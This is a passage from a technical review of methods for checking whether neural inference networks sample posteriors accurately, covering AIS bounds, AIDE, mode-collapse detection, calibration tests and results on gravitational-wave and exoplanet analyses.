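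Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams used their method to find out which estimators of log p(x) could be trusted. They simulated data from three models: one that sorts points into clusters, one that approximates a table of numbers by a product of two smaller matrices, and one that describes each point by a set of yes-or-no attributes. Each dataset had 50 points in 25 dimensions. The longest forward and reverse runs gave values within 1 nat of each other on all three datasets, and Grosse et al. treated the average of the two values as the true value.

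One comparison measured how long each estimator took to bring its typical error below 10 nats, roughly the accuracy needed to tell the models apart. The few that succeeded included sequential Monte Carlo, which adds the data points one at a time, and nested sampling, which works through regions of increasing likelihood.

| Model | AIS | Sequential Monte Carlo | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
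| Clusters | 38 seconds | 10 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Matrix product | 1.6 seconds | not reached | not reached |
| Yes-or-no attributes | 16.5 minutes | between 20.5 and 69 minutes | 15 minutes |

Of the one-step methods, importance sampling from the prior greatly underestimated the log marginal likelihood, and the harmonic mean greatly overestimated it. Neither improved noticeably on the clustering model when run for 100 times as long. Averaging 25 runs barely improved any estimator that was already inaccurate. Variational inference took 0.1 seconds per run, but its best lower bound on the clustering model was still 15 nats too low after many restarts. Starting it from the explanation that had generated the data did not help, which suggests that the error came from too simple a family of approximations rather than from the optimizer.

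The stability of the wrong estimates is the important result for someone checking a network. An estimate that no longer changes with more draws may still be hundreds of nats from log p(x), and only a bound from the other side reveals this.

The experiments used fixed values for settings such as the noise level. Analysts often give these settings very broad priors, and data simulated from such priors tend to be either pure noise or trivially easy to explain. Such data can be a poor test of a network.

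### From simulated to real data

Grosse, Ancha and Roy extended the method to judge the draws as well as the estimate of p(x). They proved that the average gap between forward and reverse runs is at least the Jeffreys divergence between the posterior and the final states of the forward runs. The gap covers the whole path, so it could in principle be much too large. They tested this on a grid of 49 states, small enough to compute both quantities exactly. With 1,000 intermediate distributions, the results were:

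| Target distribution | True Jeffreys divergence | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with similar probabilities | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Random, with separate peaks | 1.840 | 2.309 |
| Four regions separated by a barrier | 1.085 | 1.184 |

In the easy case, the gap was far larger than the true divergence but still small enough to show that the sampler worked. In the two hard cases, it was within 26% and 9% of the true divergence.

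The BREAD protocol ("Bounding Divergences with REverse Annealing") is designed for real data. The analyst first fits the model to the real data and keeps the fitted hyperparameters, such as the noise level. The analyst then simulates a new dataset with those hyperparameters and measures the gap between the upper and lower bounds on it. Finally, the analyst runs AIS forwards on both datasets with increasing numbers of steps and compares the two curves of lower bounds. If the curves level off at the same rate, the analyst assumes that the sampler is about equally accurate on both datasets.

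BREAD relies on two assumptions that it cannot verify. The first is that a short MCMC run from the fitted settings gives something close to an exact posterior draw. For an exact draw, the settings would have to be sampled from their prior along with everything else. In a regression test, the upper bound was the same whether this run had 10 steps or 10,000, which supports the assumption for that model. The second is that similar curves mean similar accuracy. The paper calls this a heuristic and says a stronger test would be preferable. The curves for a real health dataset and a simulated one levelled off at about the same rate, but the true accuracy on the real data remained unknown.

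The second assumption is riskier for a trained network. A checker could compare the network's lower bounds on real and simulated observations as K increases, but those bounds use only the network's own draws. If the network misses a mode on real data because the data differ from its training data, its lower bound can still level off smoothly, but at a lower value. Running forward AIS on the real observation also helps, because a result well above the network's own estimate of log p(x) is strong evidence that the network has missed part of the posterior.

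### Comparing with a trusted sampler

AIDE (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka) works on real data by replacing exact posterior draws with draws from a gold standard, a slower sampler that the checker trusts. It estimates the Jeffreys divergence between this sampler and the one under test, and neither needs a computable density. For draws from both samplers, AIDE estimates the densities by simulating the samplers' internal choices, as with the extended weights described earlier, and adds the two average log ratios.

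Errors in the density estimates can only increase the result on average, so AIDE overstates the difference between the samplers. Simulating more internal choices per draw reduces this excess. If the sampler under test is a network with an exact density, only the gold standard contributes to the excess.

In one experiment, the posterior had two modes and the sampler under test drew from a proposal that covered only one of them. Its estimates of log p(x) suggested that it had nearly converged, but AIDE's estimate of the divergence was large. Another experiment compared the average number of clusters that two samplers found in a dataset. By this measure, a sampler that drew from the prior looked accurate. AIDE detected the inaccuracy because AIDE compares entire distributions instead of one summary.

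The result depends on how accurate the gold standard is. In a time-series model where exact posterior draws were possible, a good approximate sampler gave almost the same AIDE estimates as the exact one. But if the gold standard misses the same mode as the network, the divergence between them will be close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka suggest first testing the gold standard on simulated data with bidirectional Monte Carlo, and concede that some subjective judgement remains.

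Grosse, Ancha and Roy criticized an earlier version of the idea, which averaged the log weights over samples from a reference sampler as if they came from the posterior. In their counterexample, z is 0 or 1, and the probability that z = 1 is 90% under the posterior, 50% under the sampler being tested and 10% under the reference. The computed "divergence" is −0.88 nats, although the true Jeffreys divergence is +0.88. AIDE avoids negative averages by comparing the two samplers with each other, but the reference may still be far from the posterior.

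### Upper bounds from the network's draws

Some upper bounds appear to avoid the need for posterior draws altogether. The average of w² is at least the square of the average of w, so

log p(x) ≤ ½ · log (average of w² over the network's draws)

This is the chi-square upper bound. *DiPOD* (2026), a paper on training diffusion language models, uses a more general version with other powers of w. The gap between that version and the true value is a Rényi divergence. For the pump, the chi-square bound is −2.158, which is above the true log marginal likelihood of −2.303.

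The inequality is correct, but the checker has to estimate its right side from a batch of draws. In any batch, that estimate equals log p̂(x) − ½ · log e, where e is the estimated sample efficiency, so it adds no information to these two numbers and fails whenever they do. In a batch of 100 pump draws without a cracked shaft, the lower bound is typically −2.393 and the supposed upper bound −2.382, which are close to each other but both too low.

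The failure can be much worse. Suppose a network gives half of the posterior a total probability of one in a million and reproduces the other half perfectly. The exact chi-square bound and the exact EUBO are both 6.2 nats above log p(x). But 99% of batches of 10,000 network draws contain nothing from the neglected half. All the weights in such a batch are equal, so the estimated lower and upper bounds are both 0.69 nats below log p(x). An exact posterior draw has a 50% chance of landing in the neglected half, where its log weight is 13.1 nats above log p(x). If the network had the same fault on all observations, one exact draw from each of ten simulated observations would reveal it with a probability of 99.9%.

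If the network assigns exactly zero probability to the neglected half, the chi-square value would be 0.69 nats too low even with infinitely many draws from the network. The inequality does not apply then, because the weights no longer average to p(x).

### Two-sided bounds for learned samplers

In the benchmark by Blessing and colleagues, an upper bound revealed mode collapse that the lower bound did not. One target was a mixture of 40 separate Gaussian peaks in 50 dimensions, with a true log normalizing constant of 0. A single Gaussian had a lower bound of −3.69, the second best of the 12 methods tested. This is almost exactly −log 40, the value for an approximation that matches one peak perfectly and misses the other 39. Every diffusion sampler had a worse lower bound, although these were the methods that avoided mode collapse. The single Gaussian's upper bound was 164.1, far above the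 true value.

The warning against comparing samplers with and without internal variables applies to the upper bound too. On a target built from images of clothing, a single Gaussian that covered only one type of image had an upper bound of 939, while a diffusion sampler with much better coverage had an upper bound of 3,925. Among samplers of the same kind, a lower upper bound is still a good sign.

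Several later papers report both bounds. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) uses the upper bound to detect mode collapse that a good ELBO can hide. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025), which trains networks to sample molecular configurations, treats the gap between the bounds as a measure of how closely the network fits its target. The paper acknowledges that its effective sample size, by contrast, may miss mode collapse. *SPG* (2025) trains language models using the lower bound to make good answers more probable and an upper bound to make bad ones less probable.

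If log p(x) is known, the lower bound alone is enough to measure KL(q||p). *From discrete-time policies to continuous-time diffusion samplers* (2025) does this on standard test problems, comparing the true value with a one-draw and a 2,000-draw lower bound. The one-draw gap measures the sampler's error over whole paths, and the 2,000-draw gap measures the error that remains in the estimate after weighting, but neither measures KL(p||q).

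Without posterior draws or a known answer, researchers have to settle for something weaker than an upper bound. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) derives the exact upper bound, which cannot be computed because the true posterior is unavailable. It substitutes a learned prior for the posterior and calls the result a practical surrogate rather than a bound.

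Using only a lower bound can also distort comparisons between models. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model writes many candidate probabilistic models for the same data, and the method weights each one by its estimated marginal likelihood, using a many-draw lower bound with no upper bound. If the bound is 3 nats looser for one candidate than for another, the first candidate's weight relative to the second is about 20 times too small.

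## Parts of the posterior that the network never samples

Importance weighting can correct for parts of the posterior that the network samples too rarely, but not for parts it never samples. If the network misses one part and reproduces the rest well, the weights are nearly equal, which suggests a good fit even though the corrected estimates are wrong.

### Equal weights and a wrong answer

Suppose the pump's network never proposes a cracked shaft and keeps the other two hypotheses in the right proportion:

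| Hypothesis | Joint | Posterior | Network | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose mounting | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.09 |
| Worn bearing | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.09 |
| Cracked shaft | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | never computed |

Every draw has a weight of 0.09, so the sample efficiency is 100% and there is no tail from which to estimate k-hat, which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. The reweighted chance of harm is 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 5% = 2.3%, with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points from 1,000 draws, but the true chance is 11.1%. The estimate of p(x) is 0.09 instead of 0.10. More draws would shrink the standard error without correcting either estimate. The evidence upper bound is infinite here, but finding that out requires a posterior draw with a cracked shaft.

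Yao and colleagues describe the same failure for a continuous posterior with two narrow, well-separated peaks that hold 80% and 20% of the probability. A single Gaussian fitted by variational inference covers only one of them. All weights are then practically equal and k is 0, even if the Gaussian covers the smaller peak and misses 80% of the posterior. Yao and colleagues also suggest estimating KL(p||q) from the smoothed weights to detect the problem, but this fails too, because the estimate is zero when all the weights are equal.

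They expect k-hat to catch most missed modes, because a network that misses a mode usually makes other errors too. In their leukaemia example, where k-hat was 9.8, the approximation had missed one mode of a variable that controls the size of a coefficient. K-hat can fail to reveal a missed mode when the network closely fits the part of the posterior that it does sample.

### How much can go missing

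Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, built such a case with a known answer. The target was a mixture of eight Gaussian peaks in 16 dimensions, and the sampler reproduced only one, which held 13% of the probability. Its sample efficiency was between 0.98 and 1.00 in three runs, although it missed the other 87%. Xu then trained normalizing flows on the same target with the reverse KL. Flows that reached two peaks had efficiencies of 0.91 to 0.97 and missed 78% to 87% of the probability.

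Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients should stay on Path*, tested flows on a model of a quantum particle that can sit in either of two wells. They estimated each flow's efficiency once from its own draws and once from draws by a reliable MCMC sampler. If the flow covers the target, both estimates approach the same number, because the average of v² over the flow's draws equals the average of v over the target's, where v is the ratio of the target's density to the flow's. With 64 variables, flows trained by five different methods all had efficiencies of 0.90 to 0.97 when estimated from their own draws, but 0.00 when estimated from the MCMC draws.

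### Lost and misallocated probability

Xu divides the posterior into regions, one around each mode, and compares the posterior's probability for each region, p_j, with the network's, q_j. The missing mass is the sum of the shortfalls:

M = sum over all regions of max(p_j − q_j, 0)

Part of M comes from regions the network never enters, and Xu calls this lost support. The rest is misallocated: the network enters those regions, but too rarely. The two pump networks have the same missing mass for opposite reasons:

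| Network's probabilities (mounting, bearing, shaft) | Missing mass | Sample efficiency | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.10, all misallocated | 75% | 0.10 |
| 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.10, all lost | 100% | 0.09 |

The efficiency reveals the misallocation but not the loss, while comparing the average weight with the true p(x) reveals the loss but not the misallocation. Xu proved that both patterns hold in general.

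If the network equals the posterior restricted to some region S and rescaled to add up to 1, its density inside S is the posterior's divided by the posterior probability of S. Every weight then equals p(x) times that probability, and constant weights give an efficiency of exactly 1. If the network's density inside S is off by at most a factor of e^δ, each weight is within the same factor of that constant and the efficiency is at least e^(−4δ), which is 68% for errors of up to a factor of 1.1. The probability of S cancels from the calculation, so this lower bound is the same whether the network misses 1% of the posterior or 99%.

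The network's density cancels in the average weight, leaving the integral of the joint over S, which is p(x) times (1 − lost share). With a reliable value of p(x) from another source, the checker can compute the lost share. For the pump it is 1 − 0.09/0.10 = 10%. But if the network's density is positive wherever the posterior is, the average weight equals p(x), however badly the network divides its draws among the modes. The comparison then shows no loss, and a more accurate value of p(x) does not change this.

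Xu tested twelve samplers that reached every mode, most of them in the wrong proportions. They misallocated up to 64% of the probability, yet comparing normalizing constants with a separate sampling run gave a missing mass of 0.0000 for all twelve. The efficiency did fall, to 0.14 for the sampler that misallocated 64%.

Whether a mode looks misallocated or lost depends on the number of draws. A mode that gets one in 100,000 of the network's draws is misallocated in theory, but a batch of 40,000 will probably contain no draws from it, so it will look lost.

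### Why no finite test can rule out a missing mode

Xu proved that no test can certify that a network misses no part of the posterior if the test can only evaluate the joint and its derivatives at chosen points. After any such test has made N evaluations and reported a result, one can add a narrow Gaussian bump to the joint, far from every evaluated point. Because a Gaussian falls off so fast, the bump can hold 99% of the new total probability and still change the computed values by less than the rounding error. The test would then evaluate the same points and return the same result for both joints, although a network that was perfect for the original joint would miss 99% of the new one.

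There is room for such a bump if the space is large enough, since N balls of a fixed radius cannot fill a much larger ball. For example, suppose the joint integrates to 1 in 16 dimensions and a test makes a million evaluations accurate to 12 decimal places. By Xu's formula, a bump with a standard deviation of 1 is undetectable if its centre is at least 8.4 units from every evaluated point. Any ball with a radius of 20 contains such a centre.

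The theorem assumes that the joint is a black box, so a checker who knows more about it can sometimes do better. For example, if there are only three hypotheses, the checker can easily score them all, and some models provably have a posterior with only one peak. Without such knowledge, a test can find evidence of missing mass but cannot prove that no mass is missing.

### Mixing in a broad distribution

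The simplest remedy is to take some draws from a distribution that covers everything. Statisticians call the combination a defensive mixture. The checker draws from the network 90% of the time and from a broad distribution g(z) the other 10%, and divides the joint by the density of the mixture:

w = p(x, z) / [0.9 · q(z | x) + 0.1 · g(z)]

If g is uniform over the pump's three hypotheses, the mixture draws them 63.3%, 33.3% and 3.3% of the time, with weights of 0.095, 0.09 and 0.30. The average weight is again 0.10. The checker can expect 33 cracked shafts in 1,000 draws. The estimated chance of harm is 11.1%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the efficiency is 88%.

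The mixture's density is never less than 90% of the network's, so if the network covers the posterior, the mixture's efficiency is at least 90% of the network's. In the pump example, efficiency fell further, from 100% to 88%, which is evidence that the network missed part of the posterior.

The prior is often a good choice for g. It is positive wherever the posterior is, and it keeps the weights bounded if the likelihood is bounded. When the prior makes up 10% of the proposal, no weight can exceed ten times the largest likelihood.

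The method cannot find a small mode in a large parameter space. If the missed mode occupies a tenth of the range of each of 15 parameters, a uniform draw lands in it with probability 10⁻¹⁵. The checker would see an efficiency of about 90%, as expected from a harmless mixture, and no sign of the mode. The theoretical guarantee still holds, but only with far more draws than anyone could run.

### Searching for modes

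An optimizer can find a small peak that random draws would miss, because it follows the slope of the joint uphill. Xu's check uses this to estimate the missing mass:

1. Start an optimizer from many scattered points, so that each run climbs to a local maximum of the joint.
2. At each distinct maximum z*, estimate the probability around it from a Gaussian with the same height and curvature. Its integral is p(x, z*) · (2π)^(d/2) / √(det A), where d is the number of dimensions and A is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(x, z) at z*.
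3. Divide each integral by the total to estimate the posterior's share for that mode.
4. Assign each of the network's draws to the nearest maximum, count them to get the network's shares, and add up the shortfalls.

The Gaussian approximation can be crude and still give an accurate result. If it overstates every mode by the same factor, the factor cancels in step 3, so the error affects the result only when the factor differs between modes. The check also needs only draws from the network, not its density. Xu used it on a diffusion-type sampler whose density is intractable. The sampler missed 57% of the target, and the check's estimate of that share was off by less than 0.3 percentage points on average.

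On three artificial targets, Xu compared the check with the best of several sequential Monte Carlo runs. These runs estimate the normalizing constant by moving a population of draws through a series of intermediate distributions. Costs are shares of the computation used to train the sampler, and errors are average errors in the missing mass:

| Target | Mode search: cost | Error | Sequential Monte Carlo: cost | Error |
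|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gaussian peaks | 2.7% | 0.018 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| 32 peaks | 2.7% | 0.001 | 281.7% | 0.008 |
| 32 peaks, rotated and stretched | 2.7% | 0.001 | 281.7% | 0.111 |

Each of these samplers was trained for a single target. An inference network is trained once and used for many observations, but the search must be repeated for each one, so the comparison is less favourable to the search in that setting. The search also needs more computation as the number of dimensions grows. Xu extrapolates that it would need as much as training does at around 700 dimensions.

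An incomplete search can make the estimate of missing mass too high or too low. If the posterior has two equal modes and the network and the search both miss the same one, the estimate is zero instead of 0.5. Xu therefore checks whether the search has levelled off by comparing the number of modes found and their total mass with the results from a quarter as many starts. Of 60 test configurations, 16 passed this check, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. In the exception, the search had found only four of eight modes and the estimate was off by 0.29.

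This safeguard has the same weakness as the search. If a single start reaches a mode with probability α, all R starts miss it with probability (1 − α)^R. With 1,024 starts, a mode that attracts one start in a thousand goes unnoticed 36% of the time, however much posterior mass it holds.

A more realistic test was a cluster of 13 atoms, whose energy function has around 1,500 local minima. Each of five searches, using 6,000 starts, found the lowest minimum but only 413 to 446 minima in total. At low temperatures this is enough because a single minimum holds nearly all the probability. At high temperatures the heaviest modes are broad and shallow, and optimizers rarely find them. There, a search with 500 starts captured only 3% to 4% of the mass that the longer search found. Xu found no temperature at which several modes mattered and the search was reliable, so the method still lacks a successful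 test on a rugged physical problem.

The second derivatives in step 2 do not exist when explanations are discrete, but a checker can still search. Unlike in the continuous case, the joint probabilities of any set of distinct explanations add up to at most p(x). If the engineer scores all three of the pump's hypotheses, the total is 0.10, so the network's estimate of 0.09 is too low.

### Runs of another sampler

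A different sampler can supply the reference value of p(x), or draws to compare with the network's. If its estimate of log p(x) is g nats higher than the network's, the gap implies that the network misses a fraction 1 − e^(−g) of the posterior. Dax and colleagues compared their reweighted network with Bilby, a standard analysis package, and found that Bilby's log evidence for the merger GW151012 was 0.15 nats higher, with a standard error of 0.09. Taken at face value, this gap means that the network missed 14% of the posterior.

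To investigate, Dax and colleagues trained a separate normalizing flow on a million of Bilby's draws and importance-weighted new draws from it. This gave a log evidence of −16,412.89, against −16,412.88 from their own network, each with a standard error of 0.01. The agreement suggests that the network had not missed any part of the posterior and that Bilby's original estimate was slightly too high. They note that the test is not fully independent. Like any comparison with a trusted sampler, it also cannot reveal regions that both samplers miss.

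A reference run that is too short usually underestimates p(x) as well. Its estimate may then be no higher than the estimate from a network that misses several modes, and the checker wrongly concludes that nothing is missing.

Reference draws can reveal misallocated probability, since the checker can count how many fall near each mode. Xu tried parallel tempering, which runs several MCMC chains on increasingly flattened versions of the target and lets them exchange positions. On a target with 32 modes and a true missing mass of 0.9854, it estimated the missing mass as 0.9732 after 1,000 steps and 0.9854 after 3,000. The longer run took about 16 times as much computation as the mode search. Parallel tempering is still useful where optimizers do badly, for example on broad, shallow modes, but it too misses any mode that no chain has visited.

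For variational inference, Yao and colleagues also recommend repeating the fit from widely scattered starting points. Different fits may settle on different modes, which shows that there is more than one. Someone checking an inference network could compare several independently trained networks, though networks with the same design and training data may well miss the same parts of the posterior.

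### Calibration on simulated data

Simulation-based calibration, described earlier, takes its true values from the prior instead of from the network, so it can expose a mode that the network never proposes. Suppose every simulated observation had a posterior like Yao's, with 80% of the probability in a lower peak and 20% in an upper one, and the network found only the lower peak. The true value would lie above all the network's draws in a fifth of the simulations. With a calibrated network, this would almost never happen.

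Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, point out that errors in opposite directions can cancel when averaged over the prior, and that a failure on a small set of observations can go unnoticed when the network works on most others. Comparing log-likelihoods as well as parameters fixes one weakness mentioned earlier, because it detects a network that always returns the prior.

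Säilynoja and colleagues propose a version that focuses on the actual observation x. The checker draws an explanation from the network given x, simulates a second observation y from it, and then draws new explanations from the network given both x and y. If the network's posteriors are correct in both cases, the first explanation is equally likely to take any rank among the new draws. Repeating this many times tests calibration near x. The network must accept the larger dataset, but each run takes a fraction of a second, so the whole test takes only seconds.

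Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models of human decision-making that combine response times with brain recordings. Both networks passed the ordinary calibration test. When the test was conditioned on either of two real datasets, however, one network was badly miscalibrated for the average time the brain takes to encode an image.

The conditional version, however, loses the main advantage of the original because its explanations come from the network under test. Säilynoja and colleagues think a biased method is very unlikely to remain consistent as data are added, and they call passing the test necessary but not sufficient. The bias does remain consistent when a network omits a hypothesis entirely. The network that never draws a cracked shaft returns the exact posterior of a different model, in which shafts cannot crack. If it does the same after a second vibration reading,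 its answers are perfectly consistent and it passes. The ordinary test would catch the omission because some of the simulated pumps have cracked shafts, so a checker should run both tests.

### Whether forward-KL training ensures coverage

Dax and colleagues expect a network trained with the forward KL, as theirs was, always to cover the entire posterior, because KL(p||q) becomes infinite if the network leaves out any part of it. Minimizing the reverse KL gives no such guarantee, so the evidence can be biased even at an efficiency close to 1. *Rapid inference and comparison of gravitational-wave population models with neural variational posteriors* (2025) draws the same contrast between the forward and reverse KL.

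Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, object that this holds only for the exact divergence. In practice, training averages over a finite set of examples instead of the full posterior, so a mode missing from the examples adds nothing to the loss. On a two-dimensional target with four wells, a flow they trained with the forward KL reached only two. Its efficiency was 0.978, but its draws covered only 52% of a set of reference points. When they added a search for modes to the training, the flow reached all four wells.

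This result does not directly contradict Dax and colleagues, because the training examples came from a different source. DINGO's training pairs come from simulating the model, so every mode appears among them in the correct proportion, apart from random variation. Feng and colleagues could not sample their target, so they used an approximate sampler built from the flow itself, and it missed the same wells as the flow. Vaitl and colleagues estimated the forward KL by reweighting the flow's own draws, which has the same weakness. With 8 variables, standard forward-KL training still reached an efficiency of 0.84, measured with the reference draws, compared with 0.03 for standard reverse-KL training. With 32 variables, both fell to 0.00.

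Training can still miss a rare mode by chance. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical study of how language models learn from text by maximum likelihood, which also minimizes a forward KL. In its simplest example, an event has probability p and the training set has n examples. If n = 1/p, the event has a 37% chance of never occurring in the data. The best-fitting model then gives it probability zero, so the true KL(p||q) is infinite even though the training loss looks perfect.

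They also proved what a small forward KL does guarantee. The share of the posterior where the network's density is at least N times too low is at most

KL(p||q) / (log N − 1)

Nobody can measure this KL in language modelling, because the true density of text is unknown. But a checker with a joint density can bound the average KL over simulated observations, because the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on log p(x) is at least as large as that KL. If the average gap is 0.5 nats, the network assigns a density 1,000 or more times too low to at most 8.5% of the simulated explanations.

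By the same formula, the forward KL penalizes a small omission only lightly. If a mode holds 1% of the posterior and the network's density there is a million times too low, the divergence is only about 0.13 nats. A batch of 100,000 draws would have a 0.1% chance of including that mode. Normalizing flows rarely give a density of exactly zero, so a density that is far too low is the more realistic failure.

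*BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of thin tails in practice. The team trained a gravitational-wave network with the forward KL and tested its reweighted answers on 512 simulated signals in Gaussian noise and 512 in real detector noise. The answers were well calibrated out to about three standard deviations and over-confident beyond that. The evidence is weak because the effective sample size averaged only 15, which is too few draws to describe the tails of a distribution.

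Forward-KL training on simulations therefore gives good reason to expect the network to cover the larger modes when observations resemble those in the training set. It gives no assurance about rare modes, or about real data that the simulator would not produce.

### When the provider knows the test in advance

A provider who is judged by sample efficiency can raise it by leaving out hypotheses. The original pump network has an efficiency of 75%, and deleting the cracked-shaft hypothesis raises it to 100%. A provider can also do this unintentionally, by training twenty networks and submitting the one with the highest efficiency, which may be one that lost a difficult mode. Selecting by the ELBO would have kept the original pump network, which has the higher ELBO (−2.36, compared with −2.41 for the network without the cracked shaft).

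A dishonest provider can adapt to the other tests as well. If it knows where the mode search starts, it can omit a mode that those starts never reach. If the network can distinguish simulated observations from real ones, it can sample correctly on the simulations, drop a hypothesis only on real data, and still pass ordinary calibration tests. It may also pass the conditional version, because a posterior that omits a hypothesis cleanly is still self-consistent.

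The checker should therefore choose the random starts, the broad distribution and the simulated observations only after the provider has frozen the network, so that the provider cannot know them beforehand. It should also plan for the mode that is hardest to find, not a typical one. To have a 99% chance of finding a mode that attracts one start in a hundred, the search needs about 460 starts, and for one in ten thousand it needs about 46,000. The defensive mixture, the mode search and the reference run matter most here because they use the real observation, so a network cannot pass them by being accurate only for other observations.

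Both parties fixed the joint beforehand, so the provider cannot change the joint density of an explanation that the network omits, and anyone who thinks of that explanation can score it. The checker can invite domain experts or rival providers to propose explanations for the same observation. For the pump, a single suggestion of a cracked shaft would be enough to expose the omission, because its joint probability is 0.01 and the network gives it zero.

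## What the check found on trained networks

In published tests, importance weighting corrected the samples from trained networks on most observations and flagged clear failures on the rest. A low score can come from a weak network, unusual data or one variable that is hard to fit, and each needs a different response.

### Forty-two black-hole mergers

Dax and colleagues set the pattern with DINGO-IS, which adds importance weights to the draws of the DINGO network. They analysed 42 mergers of black holes, using recordings from the two LIGO detectors and 100,000 draws per merger. They did this for two models of the gravitational-wave signal, with a separately trained network for each:

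| Signal model | Median efficiency | Highest | Below 1% | Time per merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMRPhenomXPHM | 10.9% | 32.6% | 4 of 42 | under 1 hour |
| SEOBNRv4PHM | 4.4% | 31.0% | 8 of 42 | about 10 hours |

The 100,000 draws were worth a median of about 10,900 exact posterior draws with the first model and 4,400 with the second, or efficiencies of about 10.9% and 4.4%. Dax and colleagues report that these efficiencies are often a hundred times those of standard samplers. With a simpler signal model and a narrower range of masses, the median efficiency over 37 events was 36.8%, so efficiency depends on how difficult the problem is as well as how well the network is trained.

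Dax and colleagues checked their corrected results for two mergers against those from LALInference, an established MCMC code. For each parameter they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far two distributions differ. Researchers in the field treat two results as indistinguishable if the largest divergence is at most 0.002 nats.

| Merger | Efficiency | Network alone | After weighting | Bilby |
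|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914 | 28.8% | 0.0072 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| GW151012 | 12.5% | 0.0534 | 0.0022 | 0.0041 |

The last three columns give the largest divergence from LALInference over all parameters. After weighting, the network's results were closer to LALInference's than those of the standard package Bilby were. This comparison covers only two mergers and the faster signal model, because conventional sampling would take months per merger with the slower one.

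### When the reference sampler disagrees

The weights also gave the log evidence of these two mergers with a standard error of about 0.01, a tenth of the error from Bilby's nested sampling. Bilby's values were higher for both, by 0.09 nats for GW150914 and 0.15 for GW151012, or 0.9 and 1.7 standard errors. Either chance or a part of the posterior that the learned sampler missed could explain gaps of this size.

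For GW151012, reweighting Bilby's draws supported the network's value. The test was 8.3% efficient and took 50 Bilby runs of about a day each on 10 cores, or about 12,000 core-hours, so Dax and colleagues do not expect anyone to use it routinely. For GW150914, a second, simpler DINGO network gave a log evidence within 0.01 of the first. Both networks learned from the same kind of simulations, however, so they could miss the same part of the posterior.

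Gebhard and colleagues met a much larger disagreement in their study of exoplanet atmospheres. They trained two networks to infer 16 atmospheric parameters from a spectrum, one a normalizing flow and the other a continuous-time flow. They then compared both with two nested samplers, nautilus and MultiNest, on a simulated benchmark spectrum:

| Method | Log evidence | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time flow, weighted | 401.843 ± 0.002 | 19.1% |
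| Normalizing flow, weighted | 401.832 ± 0.003 | 11.6% |
| nautilus | 401.844 ± 0.010 | 3.1% |
| MultiNest | 407.182 ± 0.080 | not reported |

MultiNest's figure is probably wrong, because the other three methods agree closely and earlier studies had already found MultiNest over-confident. If the figure were right, both networks would be missing 99.5% of the posterior.

Gebhard and colleagues also used the weights to find a subtler fault in both nested samplers. Both networks gave some probability to high values of a parameter that describes vertical mixing in the atmosphere, but neither nested sampler gave any. If the networks had been wrong, their draws in that region would have received weights near zero. The weights there were substantial, so the researchers concluded that the nested samplers were slightly over-confident. When a network and a trusted sampler disagree, a checker can likewise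 use the joint density to score the explanations on which they differ.

Gebhard and colleagues then compared the two networks' evidence estimates on 500 simulated spectra, which would have taken nested sampling more than a million processor hours. The estimates agreed to within three standard errors for 98% of the spectra, leaving about ten larger disagreements. Only one or two would be expected if the errors were normally distributed and their estimated sizes were accurate. For a few spectra, the error estimated from at least one network's weights was therefore probably too small, as happens when a batch misses rare draws with large weights.

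### Corrupted inputs

Dax and colleagues tested the check on data that should make the network fail. They gave DINGO a stretch of detector noise that contained a "blip" glitch (a short burst of instrument noise) but no merger. The efficiency was about 0.001%, the lowest possible value with 100,000 draws, which means that a single draw had practically all the weight. The check can detect a failure this bad but can't measure its size, because the efficiency can't go any lower.

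They also tried to deceive the network. Small changes to a real recording barely affected its output, which they attribute to the noisy training data and to a first layer built around the shapes of clean signals. They then started from random noise and adjusted it in 400 steps until the network returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914. The efficiency on this fabricated recording was 0.006%, compared with 1.48% for the same network on the real one. The check exposed the fabrication because the joint density depends on the recording itself, and the fabricated recording did not fit the parameters the network proposed. But the attack targeted only the network's output, and they did not try to fabricate data that would also produce even weights.

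Gebhard and colleagues tested what happens when the analysis assumes the wrong noise level. When the spectrum was five times noisier than assumed, the efficiency was 0.0015%, or about 1.5 effective draws out of 100,000. When they assumed five times too much noise, the efficiency was 22.6%. The assumed noise level was off by a factor of five in both cases, but only the first case produced data unlike the training data. A high efficiency therefore does not show that the noise model is correct.

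### A second gravitational-wave network

BilbyFlow, which Pinchbeck and colleagues released in 2026, brings the same approach to the Bilby package. Its median efficiency on 38 real mergers was 7%, which they consider comparable to DINGO's. Efficiency exceeded 1% for 29 of the mergers, and the lowest was 0.11%.

They also report that an effective sample size of 10,000 takes about 140,000 draws at an efficiency of 7% and about 9 million at 0.11%. On 16 processor cores, the time per merger ranged from 3 minutes to 35 hours, with a median of about 17 minutes. In a comparison on one merger, BilbyFlow took 30 minutes and ordinary Bilby took about 4 hours.

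Some later analyses need draws with equal weights. Pinchbeck and colleagues can produce them by rejection sampling, which keeps each draw with a probability proportional to its weight, but this is about ten times less efficient. They recommend adapting those analyses to accept weighted draws instead.

BilbyFlow did worse on simulated mergers than on real ones. Its median efficiency on 256 simulated signals in Gaussian noise was 1.49%, and only 57% of them reached 1%. The simulations covered the whole prior, but detectors mostly pick up mergers with favourable orientations. When Pinchbeck and colleagues kept only simulated mergers that resembled the detected ones, efficiencies rose roughly 4- to 10-fold and matched those on real events. The same selection hardly helped for simulated signals added to real detector noise, possibly because that noise contained more glitches. Average efficiency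 on simulations can therefore understate or overstate efficiency on the observations a user cares about.

### Correctable and hopeless datasets

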